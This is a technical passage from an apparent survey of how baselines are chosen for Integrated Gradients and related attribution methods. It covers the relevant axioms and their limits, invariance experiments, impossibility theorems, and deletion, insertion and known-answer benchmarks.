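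Good pairs are also hard to make outside simple tasks. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that altered prompts are feasible for templated sentences but much harder for natural text or multi-step behaviour. A blank input would remove that work, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token as the blank input in a diffusion language model. Both ends of the path are then within the training distribution. The study claims this for the path as a whole, but training does not normally include the blends of mask and word between the two ends.

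### Objections to choosing the question

Mamalakis and colleagues limit their argument to regression models, which predict a quantity. They hold that a classifier's classes already supply the alternatives, so a single baseline with no information should suffice, as Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. The evidence from classifiers is against this view. The classes do not determine whether "apple" is compared with "orange" or "banana", and the Lending Club attributions changed with the comparison even though the decision was yes or no. Shih and colleagues found that the baseline mattered even with two classes, where there is only one alternative. On apples and oranges, black and blurred baselines tended to highlight backgrounds or edges, while their own baseline highlighted the whole fruit. They judged those maps by eye, assuming that the classifier relied on colour.

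A more serious difficulty is that many inputs can fit a question about outputs, as the neutral baselines in the pay example showed. The question becomes definite only if the user names a particular case, as Mamalakis and colleagues did with the year 2025, or adds a rule for choosing inputs. Merrick and Taly average over every accepted applicant, while Shih and colleagues use the nearest member of the rival class. These rules could give a rejected applicant quite different reasons, and the question "why was I not accepted?" does not determine which rule to use.

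Even when their questions are definite, different people may get different explanations of the same prediction. Merrick and Taly accept this as a feature of human explanation, and the answers do not contradict each other, just as a country can be hot compared with Norway and cool compared with Egypt. It is still a problem when one explanation has to serve several people. A bank, its customer and a regulator may each prefer a different comparison, and a regulator who wants to know whether a model uses some feature at all is not asking for a comparison.

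The freedom to choose a baseline also lets someone pick a comparison that hides how the model decides. Suppose the moving company has to explain why a woman scored 0 under the model that accepts only men. If the company compares her with the men, her sex gets an attribution of −1 and lifting gets zero. If it compares her with the other women who applied, every feature gets zero, because those women also scored 0. The second set of attributions is correct and satisfies completeness, but it doesn't show that the model uses sex. Readers can notice the omission only if they know the baseline.

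## Whether formal requirements single out a baseline

A rule that fixed the baseline in advance would stop anyone from picking a comparison that hides how the model decides. Researchers already choose between attribution methods by listing properties, called axioms, that any reasonable method should have, and trying to prove that only one method has them all. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients in this way, and similar reasoning might also determine the baseline, where that path starts.

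### The common axioms hold for every baseline

Completeness is the best-known axiom. The table lists five others and the reason Integrated Gradients satisfies each.

| Axiom | Requirement | Why Integrated Gradients satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions | The formula uses only the function's gradients |
| Dummy | A feature that never affects the score gets zero | Its partial derivative is zero all along the line |
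| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' attributions | The gradient and the integral of a sum are sums |
| Symmetry | If swapping two features never changes the score, and they are equal in the input and equal in the baseline, they get equal attributions | The two features are equal at every point on the line, so their derivatives are too |
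| Affine scale invariance | Recoding a feature from $x_i$ to $cx_i + d$ in the model, the input and the baseline changes no attribution | The distance grows by a factor of $c$ and the derivative shrinks by the same factor |

These axioms exclude some methods. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn mention that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance. But none of the reasons in the table depends on the choice of baseline. Integrated Gradients requires only that the partial derivatives exist almost everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input, which occasionally rules out a baseline, such as $(0, 0)$ in the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example.

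Symmetry does not favour a baseline that treats the features alike. In the pay example, $F = x_1x_2$, swapping hours and wage never changes the pay. For a job of two hours at a wage of 2, the baseline $(0, 0)$ gives 2 units of credit to each feature, while the baseline $(2, 0)$ gives all 4 to the wage. Both results satisfy the axiom, because it applies only when the two features are equal in the baseline as well as in the input.

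Sundararajan and colleagues also proposed a sensitivity axiom. If the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and have different scores, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. The axiom applies only to features that differ from the baseline, so with a black baseline it doesn't require any attribution for the black pixels of a blackbird. Sarpong and Commey add that a zero baseline can satisfy sensitivity in a misleading way, because the attribution mixes a pixel's importance to the model with its distance from zero.

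The axioms require a baseline but do not determine which one to use. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that the attributions cannot always add up to the score itself. For example, if a model outputs 5 for every input, no feature affects the score, so every attribution must be zero. Attributions that add up to the score would have to total 5.

Sundararajan and Najmi accept this and use the baseline to describe the context of an explanation. For a rejected loan applicant, they suggest a baseline with the applicant's own age and other fixed characteristics. Those features then get no credit, and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change, such as finishing high school. They acknowledge that choosing such a baseline and interpreting the result takes users more work, and that sometimes no single baseline is compelling.

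### The correction to the 2017 uniqueness claim

Sundararajan and colleagues claimed in 2017 that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry. For the first claim, they cited Friedman's theorem on cost sharing, arguing that attribution is the same problem with the baseline fixed at zero.

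Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over from cost sharing. The theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that no share is negative. Without these assumptions, methods that Friedman excluded become possible.

Their counterexample uses $F = x_1x_2$ with the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 0)$, which in the pay example is one hour of work for no pay. Consider a path that raises the wage from 0 to 1, then raises the hours from 0 to 1, then lowers the wage back to 0. Raising the wage leaves the pay at 0 because there are no hours yet. Raising the hours adds 1 to the pay, and lowering the wage subtracts 1. The attributions are 1 for hours and −1 for the wage, which add up to the correct total of zero.

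This method satisfies all four axioms. Friedman's theorem, however, allows only averages of attributions along monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction. Every monotone path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$ keeps the wage at zero and assigns both features an attribution of zero.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions when the score never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. Pay never falls when hours or wages rise, so the −1 in the counterexample violates this axiom. For smooth models, they prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is an average of monotone path methods. They extend the result to networks that use ReLU under a further technical condition.

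The proof takes the baseline as given and works the same way for any choice. It shifts the coordinates so that the baseline becomes zero, then adds a linear function steep enough that the new score never falls, so that Friedman's theorem applies. Finally, it uses linearity to subtract the added function's attributions.

The corrected theorem implies that no method satisfying the four axioms can credit a feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline, because such a feature never changes along a monotone path. The objection to blank baselines therefore applies to any other baseline too. Blur Integrated Gradients can credit such a pixel only because its path is not monotone, so it does not satisfy non-decreasing positivity.

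Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that the second claim from 2017 also needed a correction, because the symmetry axiom does not single out the straight line. A method can satisfy the axiom by following the straight line whenever two features are equal in both the input and the baseline, which is the only case the axiom covers, and taking another path otherwise.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when features are recoded by shifting and rescaling. Any baseline and input that differ in every feature can be recoded so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones, so the path must have the same shape in every case. On the path from all zeros to all ones, every feature starts and ends at the same values, and symmetry then forces the straight line. Affine scale invariance therefore fixes the path by making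 the method behave the same way from every baseline.

Integrated Gradients can also be characterised by how it divides the value of a product among the inputs. For $(x_1 - x_1')^{100}(x_2 - x_2')$, it attributes 100/101 of the value to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$, in proportion to the exponents. It is the only method that divides every such product in proportion to the exponents and whose attributions for a smooth model are the limit of those for its Taylor approximations around the baseline.

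The pay example shows what this rule leaves open. Around $(0, 0)$ the model is the single product $x_1x_2$. For two hours at a wage of 3, the 6 units of pay split evenly. Around $(1, 1)$ the same model is

$$x_1x_2 = 1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1),$$

and the last three terms are 1, 2 and 2. Hours get 1 plus half of the final 2, and the wage gets 2 plus the other half, which gives the attributions of 2 and 3 found earlier. The rule for dividing each term is the same, but the terms depend on the baseline.

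Another axiom, proportionality, does mention a specific baseline. If the score depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each attribution must be proportional to the feature's value. Suppose two investors invest 5 and 1, and the return is the cube of the total, which is 216. Integrated Gradients gives them 180 and 36, while Baseline Shapley, which violates the axiom, gives them 170 and 46. Zero is a natural baseline here because it means nobody has invested, but the axiom does not require it. With the baseline $(4, 0)$, Integrated Gradients attributes 76 to each investor, because each has invested 1 more than in the baseline.

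### Axioms for a baseline distribution

Lundstrom and colleagues also wrote axioms for methods that average over a distribution of baselines, such as Expected Gradients. Implementation invariance, linearity, dummy and affine scale invariance carry over unchanged. Four others need new versions, in which $X'$ is a baseline drawn at random from the distribution:

- Sensitivity: if the baselines differ from the input only in feature $i$, and their average score differs from $F(x)$, feature $i$ gets a nonzero attribution.
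- Completeness: the attributions add up to $F(x) - \mathbb{E}[F(X')]$.
- Symmetry: suppose swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes the score, their values are equal in the input, and swapping them in the baselines leaves the distribution unchanged. They then get equal attributions.
- Non-decreasing positivity: if the score never falls on the way from any of the baselines to the input, no attribution is negative.

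Integrated Gradients averaged over any distribution of baselines satisfies all of these requirements, so they don't determine whether to average over all loan applicants or only the accepted ones. The sensitivity axiom also permits the cancellation described earlier, in which hours got zero. The axiom did not apply there because the average pay of the baselines equalled the pay for the job.

### Two networks with the same outputs

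Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, proposed an axiom called input invariance, which has more to do with the baseline. Under this axiom, a change in how the inputs are coded should not affect the explanations if it does not affect the model's predictions.

They trained a network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with each pixel coded from 0 for black to 1 for white. It had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units. They then built a second network for the same images coded from −1 for black to 0 for white, which amounts to adding a constant $m = -1$ to every pixel. They kept all the weights and changed only the biases in the first layer. If a unit in the original network computes $w \cdot x + b$, the corresponding unit in the new network has the bias $b - w \cdot m$, so it computes

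$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b .$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the two networks have the same outputs and gradients for every image. Both were 98.3 per cent accurate.

Plain gradients gave identical heat maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. Integrated Gradients gave different heat maps with a baseline of zeros but identical ones with a black image, which Kindermans and colleagues defined as an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset.

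The zero baseline is black in the original coding, where a digit's white strokes are 1 and its black background is 0, so only the strokes can receive attribution. In the new coding the strokes are 0 and the background is −1, so the zero baseline is white and only the background can receive attribution. A black baseline avoids this change because its value shifts from 0 to −1 with the data.

The black image failed as a baseline when the researchers shifted every image by the same picture of checkered boxes instead of a constant, again adjusting the biases to cancel the shift. After this shift, a black picture is encoded as the checkered pattern, but the rule for choosing the baseline still produced a uniform image, so the checkered boxes appeared in the heat maps. This happened with both baselines.

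In another test they calculated the shift needed to make a chosen picture, a hand-drawn cat, appear in the explanation. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the handwritten digit stayed visible. Integrated Gradients then showed the cat as part of its explanation, again with both baselines. One method in the study, PatternAttribution, was unaffected because it calculates its reference point from the covariance of the data, which does not change when someone adds a constant.

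### Recoding the baseline with the data

In the pay example, suppose we recode hours and wage by adding 1 to each, so that $u_1 = x_1 + 1$ and $u_2 = x_2 + 1$. The model becomes $(u_1 - 1)(u_2 - 1)$, and the job of two hours at a wage of 3 becomes $(3, 4)$, which still pays 6.

| Coding | Baseline as entered | Baseline in hours and wage | Score at baseline | Credit to hours | Credit to wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
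| Original | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Plus 1 | (0, 0) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Plus 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A baseline of zeros in the new coding represents minus one hour of work at a wage of −1, for which the model outputs 1. This leaves only 5 units of pay to explain, and the wage's attribution falls by 1. Recoding the baseline along with the data, as in the last row, restores the original attributions.

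The natural reply to Kindermans and colleagues is that Integrated Gradients satisfies affine scale invariance, so it also satisfies input invariance for any added constant or pattern, provided the user adds the same shift to the baseline. In the cat example, the recoded baseline would be a black image plus the cat. The difference between input and baseline would be the same as before, and so would the gradients along the line between them. The rule for choosing the baseline failed in the experiment, because filling an image with zeros, or with the smallest value in the dataset, gives a different picture after the recoding.

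The reply assumes that someone has already chosen a baseline in the original coding and knows how the coding changed. Someone who has only the second network has no earlier baseline to recode, and needs a rule that picks one from the network, the data and the input. Input invariance is a useful test of such rules, even though it cannot be used to choose between individual baselines. A rule passes if applying it to the recoded data gives the recoded version of the baseline it gave for the original data.

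The average of the training data and a random sample of training examples both satisfy input invariance, because any shift in the data moves these baselines by the same amount. A blurred copy of the input passes when the shift is the same for every pixel, but not when the shift is a picture of a cat, because blurring would smear the cat as well. The nearest neutral input passes for shifts but not for changes of scale, as the switch from hours to minutes showed. A particular case that the user has named, such as the temperature map for 2025, passes trivially. Input invariance therefore rules out some baselines, but those that remain can give very different explanations.

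A default baseline of zero fails the test because it specifies a number rather than a situation. It is safe when zero has a fixed meaning, as with durations, where zero hours is also zero minutes. It is unsafe when zero is set by convention, as with temperature in Celsius or pixel values after preprocessing.

### Aligning a baseline with the heartbeat

Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026), in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, deal with another kind of shift. They reject a baseline of zeros for electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, because no state of the heart produces a flat signal. They instead use a recording of the person at rest, since cardiologists judge a recording by comparing it with a resting one.

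A resting recording may start at a different point in the heartbeat from the segment being explained. If it does, the difference $x_i - x_i'$ compares one phase of the heartbeat with another, and the attributions reflect the mismatch. Getnet and colleagues therefore slide the resting recording along in time until it best matches the segment. If $t_k$ are the values of the segment, $b_k$ those of the resting recording and $P$ the length of one heartbeat, they choose the shift

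$$s = \arg\max_{p \in \{0, \dots, P-1\}} \Big|\sum_k t_k\, b_{(k+p) \bmod P}\Big| .$$

"Shift-invariant" here refers to the starting time, not to a constant added to the signal as in the MNIST experiment.

Getnet and colleagues tested the method on 54 people, who each sat, stood, walked, climbed stairs, went down stairs, skipped and ran for two minutes per activity. A network recognised the activity from the ECG with 98.5 per cent accuracy. The highest attributions fell mostly around the P and T waves, two low waves on either side of the tall spike in each heartbeat. The spike received little attribution. They find this plausible because exercise changes the waves more than the spike.

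The alignment may be part of the reason. The sum is largest when the tall spikes in the two recordings coincide, which makes the difference between input and baseline small there. The study reports no comparison with a zero baseline or an unaligned resting recording, so it doesn't show how much the alignment changed the explanations. The requirement that starting time should not matter helps choose among shifted copies of a resting recording, but the decision to use a resting recording came from medical practice.

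### The limits of complete and linear methods

Formal results can also show that users cannot answer some questions with an attribution method, whichever baseline they pick. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model behaves near the input. A loan applicant may ask whether a slightly higher income would help, and a doctor may ask whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Their theorems cover every complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. The theorems require only a weak form of linearity. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's function.

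Their central result is that a feature's attribution does not constrain how the model responds to small changes in that feature. For any behaviour near the input and any number, there is a model that behaves that way and for which the feature's attribution is that number.

Two models with a single feature show why. Suppose the input is 2, the baseline is 0, and the user cares about changes of up to 0.5. Near the input, one model outputs $x$ and the other outputs $4 - x$, so both output 2 at the input, but one rises and the other falls as the feature increases. Below 1.5, each model follows a straight line that reaches 6 at the baseline. By completeness, the attribution is $2 - 6 = -4$ for both models, so the user cannot tell from it whether raising the feature would raise the score. With more features, the construction sums one such function per feature, and linearity keeps their attributions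 separate.

Bilodeau and colleagues express the consequence in terms of a test that uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects a behaviour when the model has it, and its specificity is the probability that it raises no alarm when the model does not. They take the worst case over all models. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and always saying yes scores 1 and 0. They prove that

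$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

so no test based on the attributions can be guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the model class includes functions that bend as in the example, and ordinary ReLU networks can represent such functions. It also assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user cares about. A single baseline meets this condition if the feature's baseline value is further from its actual value than the largest change of interest. A distribution of baselines meets it if at least one training example is outside the range. Black images, average patients and random training examples usually meet the condition, so switching between them does not avoid the theorem's conclusion.

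A baseline very close to the input escapes the theorem, but the attribution divided by the distance is then almost the same as the gradient at the input, which brings back the saturation problem that Integrated Gradients was meant to solve. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* describes a related conflict between completeness and local behaviour, using a model that outputs 1 when $x_1 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, with a baseline where the output is 0. Well above the threshold, small changes to either feature have no effect, so a method based only on local behaviour would give both features zero, but completeness requires the attributions to add up to 1.

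The worst case may be rare among models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. They considered one-feature models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, and proved that for a range of baseline distributions, the attribution and the slope at the input have different signs at least a quarter of the time.

They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the effect. They ran Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros and with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum. The zero baseline was generally worse, but both were often close to chance. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

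These results count against using attributions to predict the effect of small changes, as people do in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The attributions can still be correct as comparisons with the baseline. In the two-model example, the score is 4 lower at 2 than at the baseline of 0, so the attribution of −4 is correct.

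The theorem does not apply to some approaches. In a linear model, attributions reveal how each feature affects the score. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient is reliable in any model that has one at the input. For larger changes, the user can test a feature without a baseline by altering it at random many times within the range of interest and running the model each time. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, the chance of missing an effect shrinks towards zero as the number of runs grows. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking a ten-pixel watermark in this way takes about 20,000 runs to detect an effect more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms.

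## Whether tests can show that one baseline is better

Formal requirements leave many baselines to choose from, so researchers also compare baselines by experiment. They explain the same predictions using several baselines and score the explanations. Scoring is difficult because nobody knows the correct explanation of a large network's prediction. Most researchers therefore remove the features that an explanation ranks highest and see how the model responds. Others build artificial problems for which they know the correct explanation in advance.

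### Judging heat maps by eye

The easiest way to compare baselines is to look at the heat maps and prefer the one that best highlights the object. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee show how this can mislead, using an altered version of MNIST. They added a patch to the top left corner of each image and set its brightness to $255 \times y/9$ for the digit $y$, which is black for a 0 and white for a 9. A network trained on these images was more than 99 per cent accurate. Removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

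They then compared two heat maps. An edge detector with some smoothing, which does not use the network, outlined the digit. Expected Gradients, with training images as baselines, highlighted the corner. Most people would choose the edge detector's map because it matches their own idea of how to recognise a digit, but it is wrong about this network.

A common check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the heat map changes, as Shih and colleagues did with their generated baselines. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee found a case where this check is also unreliable. They scattered noise across each MNIST image and made its brightness encode the digit. Expected Gradients then gave matching heat maps for an accurate network and one with random weights. The data were contrived, but the maps for the accurate network were not wrong, so failing the check does not prove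 that an explanation is bad.

### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test measures the network's behaviour instead. The tester replaces features one at a time, highest attribution first, and records the network's score after each replacement. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly. In an insertion test, the tester starts with every feature replaced and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the score rise quickly.

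Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define both scores as sums over these steps. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ features with the highest attributions and $r$ the replacement values. In the notation used for Baseline Shapley,

$$\text{Deletion} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} F\big(r_{T_k}; x_{N \setminus T_k}\big), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} F\big(x_{T_k}; r_{N \setminus T_k}\big).$$

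Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. Both tests need $r$ because the model requires a value for every feature. The tester must therefore choose how to represent missing features before comparing any baselines.

For a linear model, $F(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$, replacing feature $i$ with the value $r_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. The deletion score is lowest when the largest drops come first. These drops equal the Integrated Gradients attributions with baseline $r$, so no ranking can beat the one Integrated Gradients gives when its baseline matches the test's replacement values.

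Take $F = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1, 4)$. With the baseline $(0, 0)$ the attributions are 3 and 4, so the tester replaces $x_2$ first. With the baseline $(0, 3)$ they are 3 and 1, so the tester replaces $x_1$ first. The table gives the deletion scores, where lower is better.

| Replacement values in the test | Ranking from baseline (0, 0) | Ranking from baseline (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 4 |
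| (0, 3) | 9 | 7 |

Each baseline performs best on the test that uses its own values. This advantage is not guaranteed in a nonlinear network, because the score depends on combinations of features, but the same tendency is likely.

### The ablation study on photographs

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee ran deletion tests on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly. They ranked the pixels using each baseline, replaced a growing share of the top-ranked ones, and tracked the score for the correct class as a fraction of its original value. They ran the test twice, replacing pixels with mean values the first time and with values from a blurred copy of the photograph the second. They used a random ranking as a control.

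Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the researchers removed pixels by blurring. They had used the same blur to make the baseline, so each removed pixel took exactly its baseline value.

Replacing pixels with a mean may have helped the two leading baselines in a similar way, because in a linear model both act like a single baseline close to the average colour of a typical photograph. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee wonder whether the uniform-noise baseline would do even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise, and whether the training-image baseline would do even better if the test replaced them with parts of another image. They did not run those tests.

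Replacing single pixels removes little information, because the neighbouring pixels show roughly what was there. The researchers therefore also replaced a box centred on the heat map's centre of mass. All the baselines then did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise, probably because most objects are near the middle of the photograph, where any map's centre of mass also tends to be.

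The comparison also used 500 samples for every baseline. A constant baseline usually needs fewer samples than a distribution to give an accurate result, so it is unclear how many samples each should get for a fair comparison.

A baseline can also do well on one measure and badly on another. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, a baseline made by shuffling windows of the photograph had the best result of twelve on one measure for the EVA-02 model (0.913, where higher is better) but the worst on the other two, including a deletion test (0.659, where lower is better). Uniform noise beat zeros on one of these measures with EVA-02 but did worse than zeros on the same measure with the network ResNet101 (0.455 against 0.489).

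### Tests on tabular data

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran deletion tests on five tabular datasets.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Records | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Activity Recognition | Which of six activities a person is doing, from motion sensors | 10,299 | 561 |
| Fraud Detection | Whether a card transaction is fraudulent | 50,000 | 30 |
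| Communities | Whether a US community has a high rate of violent crime | 1,993 | 100 |
| Spambase | Whether an email is spam | 4,601 | 57 |
| COMPAS | Whether a defendant will reoffend | 7,214 | 11 |

They compared six kinds of baseline: a constant, the most distant valid input, a blurred copy, Gaussian noise around the input, uniform noise, and a sample of training records. They used each kind with Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, and the related method DeepLIFT. They left out the neutral baseline because no public software for it existed. A blurred record depends on the arbitrary order of its columns, so they calculated the blurred baseline for 1,000 random orders and averaged the results.

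They replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the fall in the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. For the three gradient-based methods, they used a network with only one hidden layer, because deeper networks tend to dampen input noise and would have hidden the effect of the replacement.

No baseline was best throughout. Constants, blurred copies, Gaussian noise and training samples were competitive when results were averaged over the datasets. Uniform noise and the most distant input often did little or no better than a random ranking. On the fraud data, all the baselines did equally well. Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data, but leave a detailed analysis to future work.

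Uniform noise, one of the best baselines for photographs, was one of the worst for tables. This may be partly because a random combination of a person's age, record and charges describes nobody in the data. The constant baseline of zeros did well, but the researchers had rescaled every continuous feature to average zero, so this baseline set each of those features to its average. The result therefore gives little evidence about how zeros would perform in the original units.

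### Rankings that change with the replacement value

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs using the deletion test. They kept the network (ResNet50), the photographs and the explanations the same, and changed only the values that replaced removed pixels. The eleven replacements included zeros, average and median colours, several kinds of noise, shuffled pixels, and images with scrambled Fourier components. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could choose a replacement that favours a particular method. They found the same instability in a vision transformer, a network with a very different design.

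They compared methods, not baselines for Integrated Gradients, but the same problem applies to baselines because each one produces its own ranking of the pixels.

They trace the problem to the linear model. They prove that when the test replaces features with zeros, the best possible rankings come from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and two methods that hide parts of the input. All of these rank features by $w_ix_i$. They claim that when the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to each removed feature, the best rankings come from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which rank features by $w_i$ alone.

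The claim about noise contains a sign error. The noise averages one half, so adding it to feature $i$ raises the score by $w_i/2$ on average. In the example $F = 3x_1 + x_2$ at $(1, 4)$, adding noise to the feature with the larger weight first gives expected scores of 8.5 and 9, for a total of 17.5. Starting with the smaller weight gives 7.5 and 9, for a better total of 16.5. The plain gradient would give the best order if the test subtracted the noise. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best order depends only on the weights when the test uses noise, but on both the weights and the input when it uses zeros.

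The insertion test's ranking of the methods on ResNet50 changed much less with the replacement than the deletion test's did, but this stability is not evidence that the test measures what the network relies on. About 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from the training distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to it. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, so it favours pixel rankings that produce images similar to the training data in the fewest steps, whatever the replacement.

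Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score does not solve the problem either. Researchers had proposed this difference as a more consistent measure, and the Spectral Integrated Gradients study used a similar difference to compare black, average and blurred baselines. Picard and colleagues calculated it for twelve methods and ten replacements, and the ranking of the methods still depended on the replacement.

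### The trade-off between removal and realism

Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information and keeps the image realistic for the network. They measured removal by how far the class scores fell, and realism by the distance, in the network's internal features, between the altered image and the nearest training image. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also produced less realistic images. Many of them also failed to act as an empty input, because ResNet50 often predicted some class with high confidence when given an image made only of replacement values.

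A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but it may restore the evidence the test is meant to remove. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A deletion test removes the snow, but the generative model paints it back in to match the rest of the winter scene. The network's score hardly changes, so the test penalises an explanation that correctly highlighted the snow. In another example, one method picked scattered pixels and another picked a coherent region, but the generative model rebuilt nearly the same picture both times, so the two methods would have received similar scores.

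They conclude that a replacement should depend on the network and not on the photograph. Their own is an image that makes all the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. They describe an image by its Fourier components, which are waves with a strength $\rho$ and a phase $\varphi$. They fix the strengths at their average over the dataset, so that the image keeps the overall texture statistics of photographs, and adjust only the phases:

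$$\varphi^{*} = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\lVert h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(\rho e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\rVert^2, \qquad r = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(\rho e^{i\varphi^{*}}) .$$

Here $h$ is the network up to its second-to-last layer, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image. If the activations reach zero, the class scores equal the biases of the last layer.

This replacement offered a better trade-off than the standard ones. However, the comparison favours it because it minimises the activations that produce the class scores, and small class scores count as successful removal. The search may also fail to find the best image. The images for nine networks looked very different, which supports the view that what counts as empty depends on the model. A deletion test with this replacement assumes that view, so it cannot help decide between that view and, for instance, averaging over real data.

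### Retraining after removal

Deletion tests give a network images unlike those it was trained on, so its score may fall because the images are unfamiliar and not because important information is gone. The ROAR test, which Izzo and colleagues applied to the neutral baseline, avoids this problem by retraining the network on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. It then compares the drop in accuracy with the drop from a random ranking of pixels.

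The test still has to replace pixels with some value, usually the mean of each colour channel, according to *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020). Replacing a pixel that already has this value changes nothing, so the test misses its importance, as a baseline of that colour would. The retrained network may also learn from the outline of the replaced area, which can reveal the shape of the object.

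Arras and colleagues object that retraining evaluates a different model from the one being explained. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee give an example. Suppose two features are highly correlated and the original model uses only the first. A correct explanation gives the first feature all the credit. Removing that feature barely lowers accuracy, because the retrained model learns to use the second one instead, so the test would give a correct explanation a poor score. This limits what we can conclude from the neutral baseline's results on the credit-card records, since features in such records are often correlated.

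### Images with a known answer

Testing against a known answer doesn't require removing anything. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes with 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface, paired with questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere made of?" The question determines which object matters, and the program that draws the scene records which pixels belong to it. A good explanation should therefore give those pixels most of the credit.

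They trained a network that answered 98.2 per cent of the simple questions correctly. For each explanation method, they measured the share of the total credit that fell on the right object, using only the questions the network answered correctly. Integrated Gradients scored 0.27 with a black baseline and 0.71 with a baseline of average channel values. The average image scored slightly lower as a baseline. The best method in the study, layer-wise relevance propagation, scored 0.85.

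This is one of the clearest differences between baselines in any test. To rule out poor approximation of the integral as the cause, the researchers used up to 30,000 steps per image and discarded any explanation whose sum was off by more than 1 per cent. To check their assumption that the network uses the object, they also ran the test with only questions about colour, which nobody can answer without looking at the object, and the scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02.

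The result depends on the background, though. These scenes are mostly grey surface, so their average colour is grey, and a grey baseline gives the background almost no credit, however the network uses it. The same effect hid a blackbird's black feathers, but it is an advantage here because the designers know that the background pixels are irrelevant.

Arras and colleagues similarly expect gradient times input to improve if the images are rescaled so that the grey background is near zero. On photographs where the background matters, or where the object is grey, the same baseline could do badly. Arras and colleagues also chose the baseline using the test itself, and they acknowledge that a user without known answers could not do this. Morasso and colleagues note that the correct answer is often missing in biomedicine, where the choice of baseline may matter most.

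### Models with a known answer

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) offer a more recent benchmark, *XAI-Units*. They build small neural networks by hand, each showing one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum or an interaction between two features. Because they know how each network works, they can write down the attribution every feature should get and measure an explanation's average squared error against it.

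But knowing how a model works does not determine its attributions, as the pay example showed. Lee and colleagues therefore define the correct attribution of a feature as the change in output when that feature is set to a reference value, usually zero, which they regard as a typical neutral choice. With a reference of zero, the correct attributions for a weighted sum are $w_ix_i$, exactly what Integrated Gradients gives with a zero baseline. With a baseline of average values $\bar{x}_i$, it would give $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, and the benchmark would count the difference as an error, although each answer is correct for its own baseline.

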